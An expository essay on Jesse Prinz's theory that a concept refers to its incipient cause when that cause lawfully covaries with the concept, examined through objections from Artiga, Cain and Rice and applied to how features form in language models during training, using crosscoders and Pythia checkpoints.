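# Prinz's incipient-cause condition and what causes a language model's features when they first form

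## Causal theories of content and the features of language models

A causal theory of mental content is an attempt to explain how thoughts can be about things by what causes them. On such a theory, a thought of dogs is about dogs because dogs cause the mental representation, or concept, that occurs in the thought. Philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals, so the concept of dogs is DOG. The content of a concept is whatever it is about.

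The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the current interest in such theories to a 1977 paper by the philosopher Dennis Stampe, who argued against the older idea that a representation is about the thing it resembles. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy, apparently because Judy had the right causal part in producing it. Causal theorists hope to explain thought in the same way. Most of them require the explanation to be naturalistic, which means that it may mention causes, laws and other physical facts but may not rely on anything that already has meaning, such as a speaker's intentions. Under the same rule, anyone who built a genuinely thinking computer would have to give some of its parts content through physical conditions alone.

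### Wrong causes and the disjunction problem

The simplest causal theory of content holds that a concept means whatever causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, its leading critic, called a version of it the "crude causal theory", and Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, remarks that nobody accepts it. Artiga (2014), in *Prinz's Naturalistic Theory of Intentional Content*, shows why with the concept SNAKE. Snakes cause it, but so do lizards and wooden sticks at dusk. If SNAKE means whatever causes it, then it means snake or lizard or stick at dusk. A walker who jumps back from a stick has then made no mistake, since sticks are among the things her concept is about. She could never make one, because anything that causes the concept is part of its content.

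Fodor named this the disjunction problem in 1984, after the "or" in the resulting content. Artiga distinguishes two sides of the problem, that the content is too loose and that error is impossible. A theory might allow for some errors and still leave the content too loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out that the looseness can also arise when nobody is in error. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may cause someone to think of dogs. She believes nothing false, but the causal theorist still has to explain why DOG does not mean dog-or-question.

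Philosophers have proposed several ways to separate the causes that fix a concept's content from those that merely trigger it. Stampe suggested counting only the causes that operate under normal conditions. This excludes the stick at dusk but not the question about Fido, which anyone can ask in broad daylight. Other philosophers count only what the relevant part of the brain has the function of registering, where that function comes from natural selection or learning. Fodor proposed that the wrong causes depend on the right one. Foxes trigger DOG only because dogs do, whereas dogs would trigger it even if foxes did not. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a well-placed electrode could trigger the same brain event independently of any link between that event and dogs.

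The appeal to learning comes from Fred Dretske. In his account, a teacher trains the learner until DOG responds to real dogs and not to foxes or stuffed toys. The content is fixed when training ends, and any later response to a fox counts as an error. Fodor objected that there seems to be no principled point at which learning stops. He also objected that a fox that turned up on the last day of training would have set off DOG too, so the training fits the content dog-or-fox as well as it fits dog. A naturalistic theory cannot reply that the teacher meant dogs, because it would then rely on the teacher's intentions to fix the content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not agreed on any of the repairs.

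### The distality problem

Even if a causal theory could keep foxes and sticks out of the content of DOG, it would still face the distality problem. When someone sees a dog, light travels from the dog to the eye, an image forms on the retina, a signal runs along the optic nerve, and DOG occurs. Every link in this chain is a cause of DOG, so a causal theorist has to explain why the concept is about the dog, which is a distal (far) cause, and not about the light or a proximal (near) cause such as the retinal image. Appealing to normal conditions does not solve the problem, because even in perfect light a dog causes DOG by way of the retina.

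Solutions to the disjunction problem tend to interfere with solutions to the distality problem. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examined eight basic theories on which only causes and their probabilities determine content, and 240 hybrids of them. Some theories solved the disjunction problem and some solved the distality problem, but none solved both.

Two simple rules for determining what the concept DOG means both have trouble singling out dogs. Under the first, DOG means whichever cause is most probable, given that DOG has occurred. Dog can then never rank above dog-or-fox, because an either-or claim is always at least as probable as either of its halves. Under the second, DOG means whichever cause makes DOG most probable. Dog now ranks above dog-or-fox, provided that foxes trigger the concept less reliably than dogs do. But if the dog affects the thinker only through the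 retinal image, the image predicts DOG at least as well as the dog does, so the rule cannot rank the dog above the image.

Dretske's solution, which Garson defends, relies on animals that can detect the same thing in more than one way. A kangaroo rat might detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and one inner state responds to both. That state is no more about the sight than about the sound, which leaves the snake as the obvious candidate. An opponent could still propose that the state is about the sight-or-the-sound. Dretske replied that the rat can learn new signs of the snake, such as a smell, so no fixed list of stimuli can be the content. He conceded that this solution doesn't work for a creature with only one means of detection, such as a bacterium that finds north with an inner magnet.

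The philosopher Jesse Prinz instead appeals to a concept's history. In his account, a concept's first cause, or incipient cause, determines what the concept refers to, provided that things of the same kind also cause the concept in a lawlike way.

### How a language model learns

"Tokening" is a term from philosophy, and "token" has a different meaning in work on language models. A tokening is one occurrence of a concept, so DOG has a tokening each time somebody thinks of dogs. The term also applies to one activation of something inside a network. A token is a piece of text, either a whole word or a fragment of one. If the word "dog" is a single token and a passage contains it twice, a part of the network that responds to the word will have two tokenings.

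A language model is a neural network that estimates which token comes next in a text. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which start out random. During training, the network receives passages that people have written and, at each position, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If a passage reads "She took the dog for a walk", the network should learn to give "walk" a higher probability after "She took the dog for a". A training program works out how to change each weight to make the actual next token a little more probable, changes all the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats the process with fresh passages. The weights change only in response to errors in predicting tokens. Nobody shows the network a dog, tells it what a dog is or marks "dog" as a noun.

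Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) built the Pythia models for research on training. Each training step uses 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. Training runs for 143,000 steps, or roughly 300 billion tokens in total.

### Features, sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, the network's activity at that point. The list has 768 entries in one of the smaller Pythia models. A feature is a direction in the space of all such lists, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions among the numbers. It responds to a recognisable range of inputs. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) mention one in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* that activates on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional".

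Researchers cannot find features by looking at the 768 numbers one at a time, because networks appear to hold many more features than the list has numbers. They seem to do this by letting the features' directions overlap, so that most features are spread over many numbers and each number contributes to many features. Researchers can separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activity of the first. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each list of numbers as a sum of a few entries from that dictionary. Training penalises inaccurate rewriting and the use of too many entries at once, and the second penalty makes the autoencoder sparse.

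The features in the dictionary come without labels. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) interpreted each feature by looking at the passages of training text that activated it most strongly, which is a common method. A "dog feature" is therefore initially a feature most strongly activated by passages that have to do with dogs. This doesn't establish whether the feature responds to the word "dog", the words that tend to appear near it, or something more like the animal.

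Researchers need a model's earlier states to find out when a feature formed. Developers can preserve these by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at chosen moments in training. But if researchers fit a separate sparse autoencoder to each checkpoint, each autoencoder learns its own dictionary of features. Entry 500 in one dictionary does not correspond to entry 500 in another, so researchers cannot directly tell which features have survived from one checkpoint to the next.

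A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. It takes in every checkpoint's activity on the same piece of text and computes a single set of active features. It then uses those features to reconstruct each checkpoint's activity separately, with directions specific to that checkpoint. If a feature does not yet exist at an early checkpoint, its contribution there shrinks to almost nothing. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method, in a note they called preliminary, to compare the layers of one model or to compare different models. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied it to 32 checkpoints of a Pythia model, and one of their dictionaries had 98,304 features for a layer of 768 numbers.

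When a feature first forms depends partly on what makes it the same feature over time. A crosscoder matches features across checkpoints by the pieces of text that activate them, and allows their directions to change. Someone who identified a feature with a fixed direction might therefore date its formation differently. The matching can also be wrong. Ge and colleagues argue that a crosscoder gains little by joining unrelated features or splitting one feature into several, but they found some splitting among very active features. If early and late versions of one feature had separate entries, the late version would wrongly appear to be newly formed.

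### Models with public checkpoints

Companies rarely publish the checkpoints of their commercial models, so this research relies on a few open families, all of them small and old by the standards of 2026. The most convenient is Pythia, a set of 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Biderman and colleagues released 154 checkpoints of each model. The first is the random network before training, the next ten come after 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on up to 512, and the rest come after every thousand steps. Eight of the models learned from the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and the other eight from a copy with near-duplicates removed. Within each set of eight, all the models received the same text in the same order. Anyone can reconstruct that order and find out exactly which text a model had processed before a given checkpoint, which is especially useful for investigating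 what caused a feature.

Bayazit and colleagues studied three model families, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, each for a different reason. Pythia has closely spaced early checkpoints, which help researchers catch features as they form. OLMo trains for much longer, to 3 trillion tokens in the model they used, so it is better for testing whether features last. BLOOM was trained on text in many languages, so researchers can test whether a feature that begins in one language is later used for several. But BLOOM has far fewer checkpoints than Pythia (eight, by Biderman and colleagues' count).

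Complete records of the training text do not settle which part of a feature's history should count as its cause. People met dogs, thought about them and wrote about them. Other people collected the writing, a program cut it into tokens, and the tokens changed the weights until, at some step, a feature appeared that responds to passages about dogs. Dogs are a remote cause of the feature and tokens an immediate one, much as dogs and retinal images are in the case of sight. The disjunction problem also arises again, because the word "dog" appears in "hot dog" and "dog-eared". Dretske's concession about creatures with a single means of detection seems to raise a difficulty for a network that receives only text. However, "puppy", "barked" and "leash" are arguably different signs of the same animal, and Dretske allowed for different signs within a single sense.

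Researchers can test what a new feature responds to by running text through the checkpoint where it first appears. This test cannot establish what caused the feature to form during training. A feature might respond to all and only the passages about dogs but have formed because of how certain tokens occur together. The test therefore leaves open what causes a feature for dogs to form in a model trained only on text.

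## Prinz's two conditions: first cause and lawful covariance

For Prinz, what a concept is about depends partly on how the concept began. According to Artiga, he drew this idea from Saul Kripke's account of names and from Dretske's account of learning. He could not adopt either account unchanged, because Kripke's relies on speakers' intentions and Fodor had raised objections to Dretske's.

### Kripke's baptisms

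In the lectures that became *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke argued against the view that a name refers to whoever fits the description speakers associate with it. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that Gödel had taken the proof from its real author, an unknown man named Schmidt. If names worked by description, people who knew only that one thing would be talking about Schmidt whenever they said "Gödel". Kripke thought it obvious that they would be talking about Gödel and saying something false about him.

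Kripke proposed that a name begins with an initial baptism. Parents name a baby, and their friends pick up the name and pass it on to others. Someone at the far end of this chain refers to that baby because her use of the name goes back to the baptism, whatever she believes about him. He treated many words for kinds in the same way. Someone attaches the word "gold" to the stuff in certain samples, and from then on it applies to anything made of the same stuff. So fool's gold is not gold, however closely it resembles the samples.

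Prinz wanted similar results for concepts. A thinker can have false beliefs about water and still be thinking about it, and her thoughts are not about a perfect imitation of water. But in a baptism, the parents intend to name the baby and not the blanket around it, and Kripke required each later speaker to intend to use the name as the person she learned it from did. A naturalistic theory cannot rely on these intentions, so Prinz needed another way to determine which of the things present a concept refers to.

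### Dretske's learning period

Dretske's 1981 theory uses a strict notion of information. A state carries the information that a dog is present only if the probability of a dog, given that state and what the receiver already knows, is 1. Information in this sense cannot be false, so Dretske had to explain how a thought can be false.

His explanation relied on the learning period. The teacher shows the learner dogs close up and in good light, so the signals the learner receives carry the information that a dog is present. After that period, a poorer signal, such as the shape of a fox in the fog, can trigger DOG without carrying that information.

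Both of Fodor's objections count against this explanation. If the end of the learning period is arbitrary, so is the content of DOG, because extending the period by a week might include a fox. The second objection is that a fox that never appeared during training would have triggered DOG if it had. Dretske could not easily reply that only what happened in training counts, because his probabilities of 1 depend on laws, and laws cover what would happen as well as what does.

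### The two conditions

Prinz presented an early version of his theory in *The duality of content* (2000) and a later one in his book *Furnishing the Mind* (2002). Both distinguish two kinds of content. A concept's referential content is whatever it refers to in the world. Its other content, which Prinz called "nominal" in 2000 and "cognitive" in 2002, has more to do with how that thing appears to the thinker. The two conditions apply only to referential content.

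A critical notice of the book, also titled *Furnishing the Mind* (2006), quotes the later definition, which says that X is the content of a concept C if an X was the incipient cause of C and Xs nomologically covary with tokens of C. Artiga states the same definition with "if and only if". He adds that Prinz took the conditions to be necessary and sufficient for the great majority of concepts, but allowed that others might get their content differently.

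Prinz, as quoted in the notice, describes incipient causes as "those things that actually caused the first tokenings" of a concept. Artiga describes the incipient cause slightly differently, as whatever caused the concept to form. When a child first sees a dog and stores what she sees, one event may cause both the concept's formation and its first tokening. But if a concept formed before anything tokened it, the two descriptions could refer to different causes. This could happen with features in a network.

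Prinz defines covariance using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. A proximate, or nearby, world differs only slightly from the actual one. Xs nomologically covary with a concept C when, other things being equal, Xs cause tokenings of C in every nearby world where the thinker has C. In Artiga's example, trees would still cause tokenings of the concept TREE if they were a little taller or a different colour, or if human eyesight were slightly different.

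The words "other things being equal" allow for exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this kind of law with tree rings. A tree adds one ring a year, but it may not in a year of especially bad weather. Artiga omits the words from his statement of the condition because he thinks that appealing to normal conditions threatens the theory's claim to be naturalistic. But without them, a single nearby world in which trees happened never to trigger TREE would be enough to stop the concept from being about trees.

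Prinz's covariance condition requires dogs to cause DOG, but DOG may have any number of other causes. How often dogs and DOG have actually occurred together doesn't matter either, though it would on a more usual account of covariance. Snakes can therefore meet the condition even if a lizard triggers SNAKE. The problem is that lizards also meet it if they trigger SNAKE in all nearby worlds.

### Water, XYZ and gin

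The standard example of a lookalike comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers and taps looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, which he abbreviated to XYZ. Someone from Earth who came across XYZ would think of water, so XYZ covaries with her concept WATER just as H2O does. Artiga points out that if covariance were the only condition, WATER would mean water or XYZ. The example assumes that XYZ only has to trigger WATER wherever the thinker meets it, and need not exist in every nearby world. The notice mentions a more ordinary lookalike, gin, which can also cause someone to think of water.

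The first-cause condition alone would leave a different set of candidates for what a concept represents. Suppose a child forms the concept WATER when her father hands her a glass of it at the kitchen table. The water helped to cause the concept, but so did the glass, the table and her father. This is the same problem as the baby and the blanket, where the parents' intention picked out the baby. Here covariance can pick out the water, because water causes WATER in all nearby worlds, while kitchen tables and fathers do not.

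Covariance narrows down the candidates for what a concept refers to, and the concept's first cause determines which one it is. Water and XYZ both covary with the child's concept WATER, but only water was in the glass when she formed it, so it refers to water. If she later mistakes a glass of gin for water, the gin triggers a concept that still refers to water, so she is in error. A child on Twin Earth could have a concept exactly like hers that referred to XYZ, because XYZ was in the glass when that concept formed. In Prinz's terms, the two children's concepts would have the same cognitive content but different referential contents.

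The conditions can also leave a concept with no referential content. Suppose a dose of LSD caused the first tokening of WATER. LSD does not cause WATER in all nearby worlds, and water was not the first cause, so neither meets both conditions. If the conditions are necessary, WATER would not refer to water, no matter how often water triggered it afterwards.

### Causing a concept "in virtue of" being a dog

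The covariance condition of 2000 was stricter. As Artiga quotes it, Xs had to cause C in all nearby worlds with the same laws of nature, and to do so "in virtue of being Xs". The extra clause excludes properties that merely accompany the right one. For example, in a town that allows only dogs as pets, pets regularly cause DOG, but they do so in virtue of being dogs, not pets.

Prinz accepted that "in virtue of" needed an explanation, and gave one. A dog causes DOG in virtue of being a dog if it would not have caused DOG had it not been a dog, or if DOG had no other cause on that occasion that was sufficient by the laws of nature. This correctly implies that a pet dog does not cause DOG in virtue of being a pet, because the same dog would have caused DOG as a stray, and its being a dog was already sufficient.

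Lookalikes are harder to exclude in this way. If the liquid in the glass had not been water, it might have been milk, which would not have caused WATER, or gin, which might have. The answer depends on what would have replaced the water, which Prinz's explanation does not settle. Asking whether there was another sufficient cause does not obviously help either, because the liquid's clear, colourless look seems to have been sufficient whatever the liquid was. Artiga also objects that the clause presupposes the relation the theory is supposed to explain. The 2002 definition omits the clause.

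### Tests for kinds, appearances and individuals

A concept that someone forms on seeing a monarch butterfly could be about monarchs, about anything that looks like a monarch, or about that one insect. Prinz's book gives three counterfactual tests, which he called semantic markers, for telling these apart. As Artiga states them, a concept C is a kind concept if Xs would still cause it had they looked different, and an appearance concept if Xs would not cause it had they always looked different. C is a concept of an individual if, among objects that all look exactly like X, at most one would cause it.

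If monarchs had been blue and would still have caused the concept MONARCH, the concept is about the kind; otherwise it is about things with the familiar orange and black look. We can apply the test for individuals to the twins Judy and Trudy. Someone who knows Judy and sees both sisters together may be unable to tell which is which, but she will take at most one of them to be Judy, whereas ten identical monarchs would all trigger MONARCH.

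Prinz presented the tests as refinements of the covariance condition. Artiga replies that they are new conditions, since covariance concerns only nearby possible worlds and a world where things look different may be far away. This matters for an objection in the review of *Furnishing the Mind*, which depends on what Prinz thought concepts are. Fodor held that a concept is a symbol without parts, which separate detection mechanisms activate. Prinz identified the concept with the mechanism and called it a proxytype, a perceptual representation that a thinker retrieves from memory to stand for a category. The set of appearances a proxytype detects determines which proxytype it is.

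In a world where water looked quite different and XYZ looked the way water looks here, a proxytype that detects the familiar look would respond to XYZ and not to water. The reviewer concludes that the proxytype does not covary with water, so by Prinz's own definition it is not about water. A proxytype is itself the mechanism that detects water, so it could not stay the same if that mechanism changed, whereas Fodor's symbol could.

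The reviewer considers a reply on Prinz's behalf, that having a concept of water may only require the thinker to have, in each nearby world, some proxytype or other that water causes there. That would preserve the general link between thinkers and water, but it would not explain why this particular proxytype is about water. Prinz could also answer that a world where water looks so different is not nearby, so what happens there has no bearing on covariance. But he cannot give this answer when the same objection is raised against the kind test, because that test is explicitly about what would happen if water looked different.

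The kind test would be valuable to Prinz if it worked, because his two conditions do not solve the distality problem. When the child first saw water, an image on her retina also helped cause WATER, and similar images cause the concept in all nearby worlds, so the retinal image meets both conditions. If WATER would still respond to water after the liquid's appearance changed, it would be responding despite a different retinal image, which is a reason to think that it is about the liquid. A concept that detects only one fixed set of appearances could not respond after such a change.

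### Concepts that depend on a community

People have many concepts that they cannot reliably apply themselves. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but he could still think and talk about elms because he was willing to let experts decide which trees were elms. Such concepts are called deferential. According to Artiga, Prinz allowed that a deferential concept may have several incipient causes, since a whole community is involved in its history.

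Jade would be a natural example, though Artiga does not give it. The word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If jadeite first caused the concept in some members of a community and nephrite first caused it in the rest, a buyer who defers to that community could have a concept that refers to both. Prinz does not allow this for someone who formed a concept alone, and Artiga bases one of his objections on that difference.

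Deference raises the same difficulty as Kripke's chain of speakers. Someone who defers to experts seems to intend her word to apply to whatever they apply it to, and a naturalistic theory cannot take that intention for granted. Prinz would need to describe deference in causal terms, perhaps as a disposition to change one's use of a word when an expert corrects it.

### Does a first cause escape Fodor's objections?

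A theory of first causes does not depend on when learning ends. If a dog caused the first tokening of DOG, later lessons cannot change that, so a fox that appears a week or a year later does not affect the content. To that extent, Prinz avoids the objection that the end of the learning period is arbitrary.

Prinz may still face a similar question about when a concept begins. On his account, thinkers store perceptual representations in long-term memory, link them together and revise them over time. A child may see several animals before she has a DOG concept, and it is unclear which of these encounters counts as the first cause. Prinz's definition refers to first "tokenings", in the plural. This doesn't matter if all the early animals were dogs. If some were foxes, the choice of a starting point determines the content, just as the choice of an end point did for Dretske. Prinz is better off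 only because the period in question is likely to be shorter, and so less likely to include a fox.

Fodor's absent fox is a separate problem, and Prinz can answer it, as Dretske could not, by saying that only what actually happened counts. A fox might have caused the first tokening of DOG, but a dog did, so foxes fail the historical condition even if they would trigger DOG in every nearby world. This is the clearest advantage of replacing a training period with an actual first cause.

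The reply excludes foxes but not the either-or content dog-or-fox. Every dog is also a dog-or-fox, so a dog-or-fox caused the first tokening. If both dogs and foxes trigger DOG, dogs-or-foxes also covary with it. The 2000 clause does not exclude this content either, and on one reading it favors it. If the animal had not been a dog, it might have been a fox and still caused DOG, but an animal that was neither would probably not have caused it. On that reading, the animal caused DOG in virtue of being a dog-or-fox.

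Prinz could hold that only natural kinds count as causes, and that dog-or-fox is not a natural kind. This is a reasonable view of causes, but it is an additional principle that does not follow from the appeal to history. Dretske could have used the same principle to exclude dog-or-fox from the content of a concept learned from dogs.

Relying on a first cause also removes a safeguard in Dretske's theory, where a teacher chose the examples and made sure the learner could see them properly. A first encounter may happen in poor light or with an atypical case. If a fox in the fog caused the first tokening of a child's concept, and foxes go on causing it in all nearby worlds, then foxes meet both conditions. The concept would refer to foxes, and the child would be wrong every time she applied it to a dog.

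## Butterflies, crocodiles and other test cases for the theory

Artiga argues that Prinz's two conditions give many concepts the wrong content. Some of his examples count only against the idea that a single first cause fixes what a concept refers to. Others would count against almost any theory that relies on what would happen in other possible worlds.

### Monarchs, butterflies and insects

Suppose John forms his concept MONARCH when he sees a monarch butterfly. Every monarch is a butterfly, so a butterfly was also the incipient cause of his concept. If monarchs cause MONARCH in every nearby world, then butterflies do too, because the monarchs in those worlds are butterflies. The same reasoning applies to insects, animals and things that look like monarchs. Artiga concludes that, on Prinz's theory, John's concept means monarch or butterfly or insect and so on, and that every other concept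 has the same problem.

A concept's history explains why DOG does not refer to foxes, but it does not help here, because John saw one animal that belonged to all these categories at once. Prinz calls this the qua problem, because the question is whether the animal caused the concept qua monarch (as a monarch) or qua butterfly.

Prinz's counterfactual tests for kinds, appearances and individuals show at most that MONARCH is a concept of a kind. They provide no way to tell which kind, since monarchs, butterflies and insects all qualify.

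### Artiga's repaired theory

Artiga therefore constructs a more general test on Prinz's behalf. It applies to any two categories X and Y that both meet Prinz's conditions for a concept. The test depends on what causes the concept in the nearest possible worlds where the thinker has it and Xs are not Ys. If Xs still cause the concept there, it refers to X and not to Y; otherwise, it does not refer to X.

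We would decide between monarchs and butterflies by considering worlds that have butterflies but no monarchs. If butterflies do not cause John's concept in those worlds, his concept is not about butterflies. We would decide between monarchs and things that look like monarchs by considering worlds where monarchs look different from actual monarchs.

Artiga thinks this test fails too, because people also make mistakes in other possible worlds. In a world without monarchs, John might see a viceroy, a butterfly that closely resembles the monarch, and think MONARCH. A butterfly would then have caused his concept, so the test does not exclude butterflies. In the actual world, Prinz can count John's thinking MONARCH when he sees a viceroy as a mistake, because a monarch first caused the concept. To do the same in other worlds, he would have to require that a monarch first caused it there as well.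 Artiga considers this requirement too strong, since in many possible worlds something other than a tree first caused a person's concept TREE.

His argument works only if a few viceroys are enough to make "butterflies cause MONARCH" true. On a stricter reading, butterflies in general must cause MONARCH, and most butterflies would not make John think of monarchs. Prinz probably had the stricter reading in mind. In *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content* (2012), an earlier draft of the critique, Artiga quotes Prinz's claim that covariance limits MONARCH to monarchs and their mimics, and excludes butterflies in general. The first cause would then exclude the mimics.

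Artiga considers whether Prinz could count only the things that usually cause a concept in nearby worlds. He replies that viceroys and toys might cause MONARCH very often. But the stricter reading depends on what proportion of butterflies would cause MONARCH, not on how many tokenings of MONARCH have the wrong cause. That proportion could be small even if John met viceroys every day.

So the butterfly example is less damaging than it first appears. But the stricter reading still allows some categories that are too narrow. If the first monarch was female, then "female monarch" meets both conditions, because female monarchs in general cause MONARCH. Prinz would need another rule, perhaps that a concept refers to the broadest natural kind that meets both conditions.

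This rule still would not separate two kinds that always occur together. Cain, in *The Proxytype Theory of Concepts*, gives the example of milk. In his view, a liquid is milk because an animal produces it to feed its young. A chemically identical liquid mixed by robots would not be milk, but what Twin Earth's mammals produce for their young would be, even though it is largely XYZ. A child on Earth learns about milk from samples that belong both to this biological kind and to a chemical kind. Her concept could refer to either kind, and neither is broader than the other in her surroundings. Artiga's repaired test does not help, because both the robots' liquid and Twin Earth milk would cause her concept.

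Prinz answers that children assume the members of many categories share a hidden essence. Cain describes an experiment in which the psychologist Frank Keil showed people a picture of a raccoon and told them that dye, surgery and other changes had made it look like a skunk. Adults and children over seven still said it was a raccoon. However, Cain objects that a child with a general belief in essences still does not know whether the essence of milk is chemical or biological. He doubts that parents teach this, and Prinz, as an empiricist, cannot say that the child is born knowing it. Prinz's answer also threatens his naturalism, because an assumption about essences is itself a thought with content.

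The milk example would raise the same problem for a theory that counted every encounter instead of only the first, because a child who had drunk a thousand glasses would have met both kinds a thousand times.

### Great Danes and Chihuahuas

The stricter reading of covariance excludes butterflies from what MONARCH refers to, but it may also exclude many dogs from what DOG refers to. This is because Prinz holds that a concept is a proxytype, a perceptual representation that stands for a category. In *Concept Empiricism, Content, and Compositionality* (2013), Rice imagines Alice, who has only met Great Danes. A Chihuahua will probably not activate her representations of dogs. If those representations refer only to what they reliably detect, they do not refer to all dogs.

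Wider experience does not solve the problem. Someone who knows many breeds may have one proxytype that resembles a Great Dane and another that resembles a Chihuahua. The two would refer to different animals, although both should be concepts of dogs. A proxytype based on typical examples also misses atypical cases. Rice suggests that a typical grandmother has gray hair and enjoys baking cookies, so a proxytype with these features would not reliably detect a grandmother like Tina Turner. The first-cause condition can only narrow the content further, because a proxytype that resembles a Great Dane almost certainly came from a Great Dane.

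Prinz could return to the generous reading, on which Great Danes are enough to make it true that dogs cause Alice's concept. But on that reading, they also make it true that animals cause it. He needs a reading that includes Chihuahuas in DOG and excludes other butterflies from MONARCH, and neither of these two readings does both.

Prinz addressed this problem in a 2005 paper that Rice quotes. Prinz writes that a representation of a Pomeranian may not respond to a sheepdog, but it belongs to a mental file of varied dog representations, and any dog will reliably cause the thinker to access that file. Each item in the file can then refer to "the category that the file reliably detects".

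Rice objects that the file as a whole does not covary with dogs, because only parts of it are ever active. This objection seems too strict. A burglar alarm with a sensor on every window can detect break-ins even though no burglar sets off all the sensors. Similarly, the activation of at least one item in the file could covary with dogs.

Rice's other objection is more serious. Even if the file covaries with dogs, Prinz does not explain how an item drawn from the file comes to refer to dogs too. A causal link between the item and the file might equally make the item refer to the file itself.

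The appeal to files also makes it less clear which first cause matters. Cain points out that animals other than dogs have probably contributed to a person's dog file. If everything that helped to build the file affects its content, the file is about more than dogs. Prinz could reply that only the first cause of the file counts. But suppose a dog started the file and a fox later caused one of the representations in it. If the concept is the whole file, that representation refers to dogs and misrepresents the fox, but if the concept is the individual representation, its first cause was a fox.

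### Two kinds of tree

Artiga's next example is a concept that John applies equally to two kinds of tree, A and B. Nobody has told him about these trees, and he does not defer to experts about them. By Prinz's conditions, his concept refers only to A if a tree of kind A caused it, and only to B if a tree of kind B did. Artiga finds this implausible and thinks the concept should refer to both, because John has always treated the two kinds alike and saw one before the other only by luck.

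Luck alone is not a strong objection. The child on Earth refers to water and not XYZ because of where she happens to live, which is also luck. But she has only encountered water, whereas John has encountered both kinds of tree, and nothing about his use of the concept favors A over B.

Prinz could say that the first cause was a tree of kind A-or-B. Artiga replies that this would be ad hoc, since A and B are more natural categories than A-or-B, and that WATER might then even refer to H2O-or-unicorn.

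Prinz has a better reply if A and B together make up a natural group, such as a genus. Then a member of the genus caused John's concept, and members of the genus in general continue to cause it, so the concept can refer to the whole genus. But this reply does not work for two unrelated kinds of tree that happen to look alike. Prinz would have to accept there that John is wrong about half the trees to which he applies the concept.

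The example counts against the first-cause condition, not against covariance. If Prinz required only covariance, both kinds of tree would qualify, but he would lose his reason for excluding XYZ from the content of WATER.

### Alligators and crocodiles

A concept's first cause can also differ from everything the concept is later applied to. Prinz discusses an example in which an alligator causes John to form a concept, but John never sees an alligator again and uses the concept only for crocodiles. Artiga adds that John might become an expert on crocodiles. Under Prinz's conditions, John's concept can refer only to alligators, if it refers to anything, so John has been wrong every time he applied it to a crocodile.

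Artiga also imagines someone whose concept BUTTERFLY was first caused by a butterfly puppet. If she has applied the concept to butterflies ever since, it is hard to believe that it refers to puppets. According to Artiga's 2012 draft, the philosopher David Papineau likewise thought it too strict to require that a concept's content be whatever first caused the concept.

One of Prinz's replies is that John eventually forms a new concept, CROCODILE, whose first cause is a crocodile. Artiga asks when this happens. If it takes 56 crocodiles, John was wrong about the 55th and right about the next one, which seems arbitrary. The 2012 draft adds that John cannot form a new concept as soon as he sees a crocodile, because if every animal of the wrong kind started a new concept, nobody could ever misapply an old one. Artiga thinks that the meaning of John's concept changes gradually, and that a theory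 of first causes cannot allow for this.

A new concept might have no sharp starting date, just as childhood has no sharp end. That would not affect what CROCODILE refers to, because every candidate for its first cause is a crocodile.

But Prinz needs some reason to think that a new concept has formed. He cannot say that the reference has changed, because reference is what he is trying to explain. He could point to a change in John's memory, where representations that came from crocodiles have replaced those that came from the alligator, but people revise their representations of dogs throughout their lives. If enough revision creates a new concept, foxes that someone has repeatedly mistaken for dogs could become its first causes, and her mistakes would become correct uses. The same question arises in a network when one feature gradually replaces another during training.

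Prinz's other reply is to accept that John's concept still refers to alligators. He compares the concept to a fly swatter, which remains one even if its owner uses it only as a paperweight or a can opener. Artiga answers that a tool is a fly swatter because someone intended it for swatting flies, and a naturalistic theory of content cannot rely on intentions. He also points out that a fly swatter can become a paperweight while remaining a fly swatter, whereas Prinz does not allow John's concept to be about both crocodiles and alligators.

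These answers refute the comparison, but they do not show that origins are irrelevant. A person's ancestry stays the same whatever she does later and does not depend on anyone's intentions. Prinz would still have to explain why a concept's reference is more like ancestry than like a habit, which can change with practice.

The trees and crocodiles would be much less of a problem for a theory that included a concept's whole history. John's tree concept could refer to both kinds, and his alligator concept could gradually come to refer to crocodiles. But the theory would need a way to keep repeated mistakes out of the concept's content. If a child often mistook foxes for dogs, foxes would be part of her dog concept's history too.

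Theories that rely on history also have trouble with Swampman, an imaginary exact physical copy of a human being that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Many people think Swampman would have thoughts about the world. Covariance seems to allow for this, because dogs would trigger his DOG concept just as they trigger anyone else's. According to Artiga's 2012 draft, Prinz defined covariance in terms of possible worlds partly to deal with this case. Artiga then objects that the first-cause condition undoes this benefit, since no dog helped form Swampman's concept.

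Prinz can partly answer the Swampman case if the incipient cause is whatever caused a concept's first tokening. Swampman's DOG could then refer to dogs once a dog had triggered its first tokening. If the incipient cause is instead whatever caused the concept to form, then the incipient cause of Swampman's DOG was the lightning, and meeting a dog later would not change that.

### Is covariance circular?

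Artiga's last objection is that Prinz's explanation of reference may be circular. Prinz explains why TREE refers to trees partly by the fact that trees cause it in all nearby worlds, but perhaps trees cause TREE in those worlds because TREE already means tree. This objection does not concern first causes.

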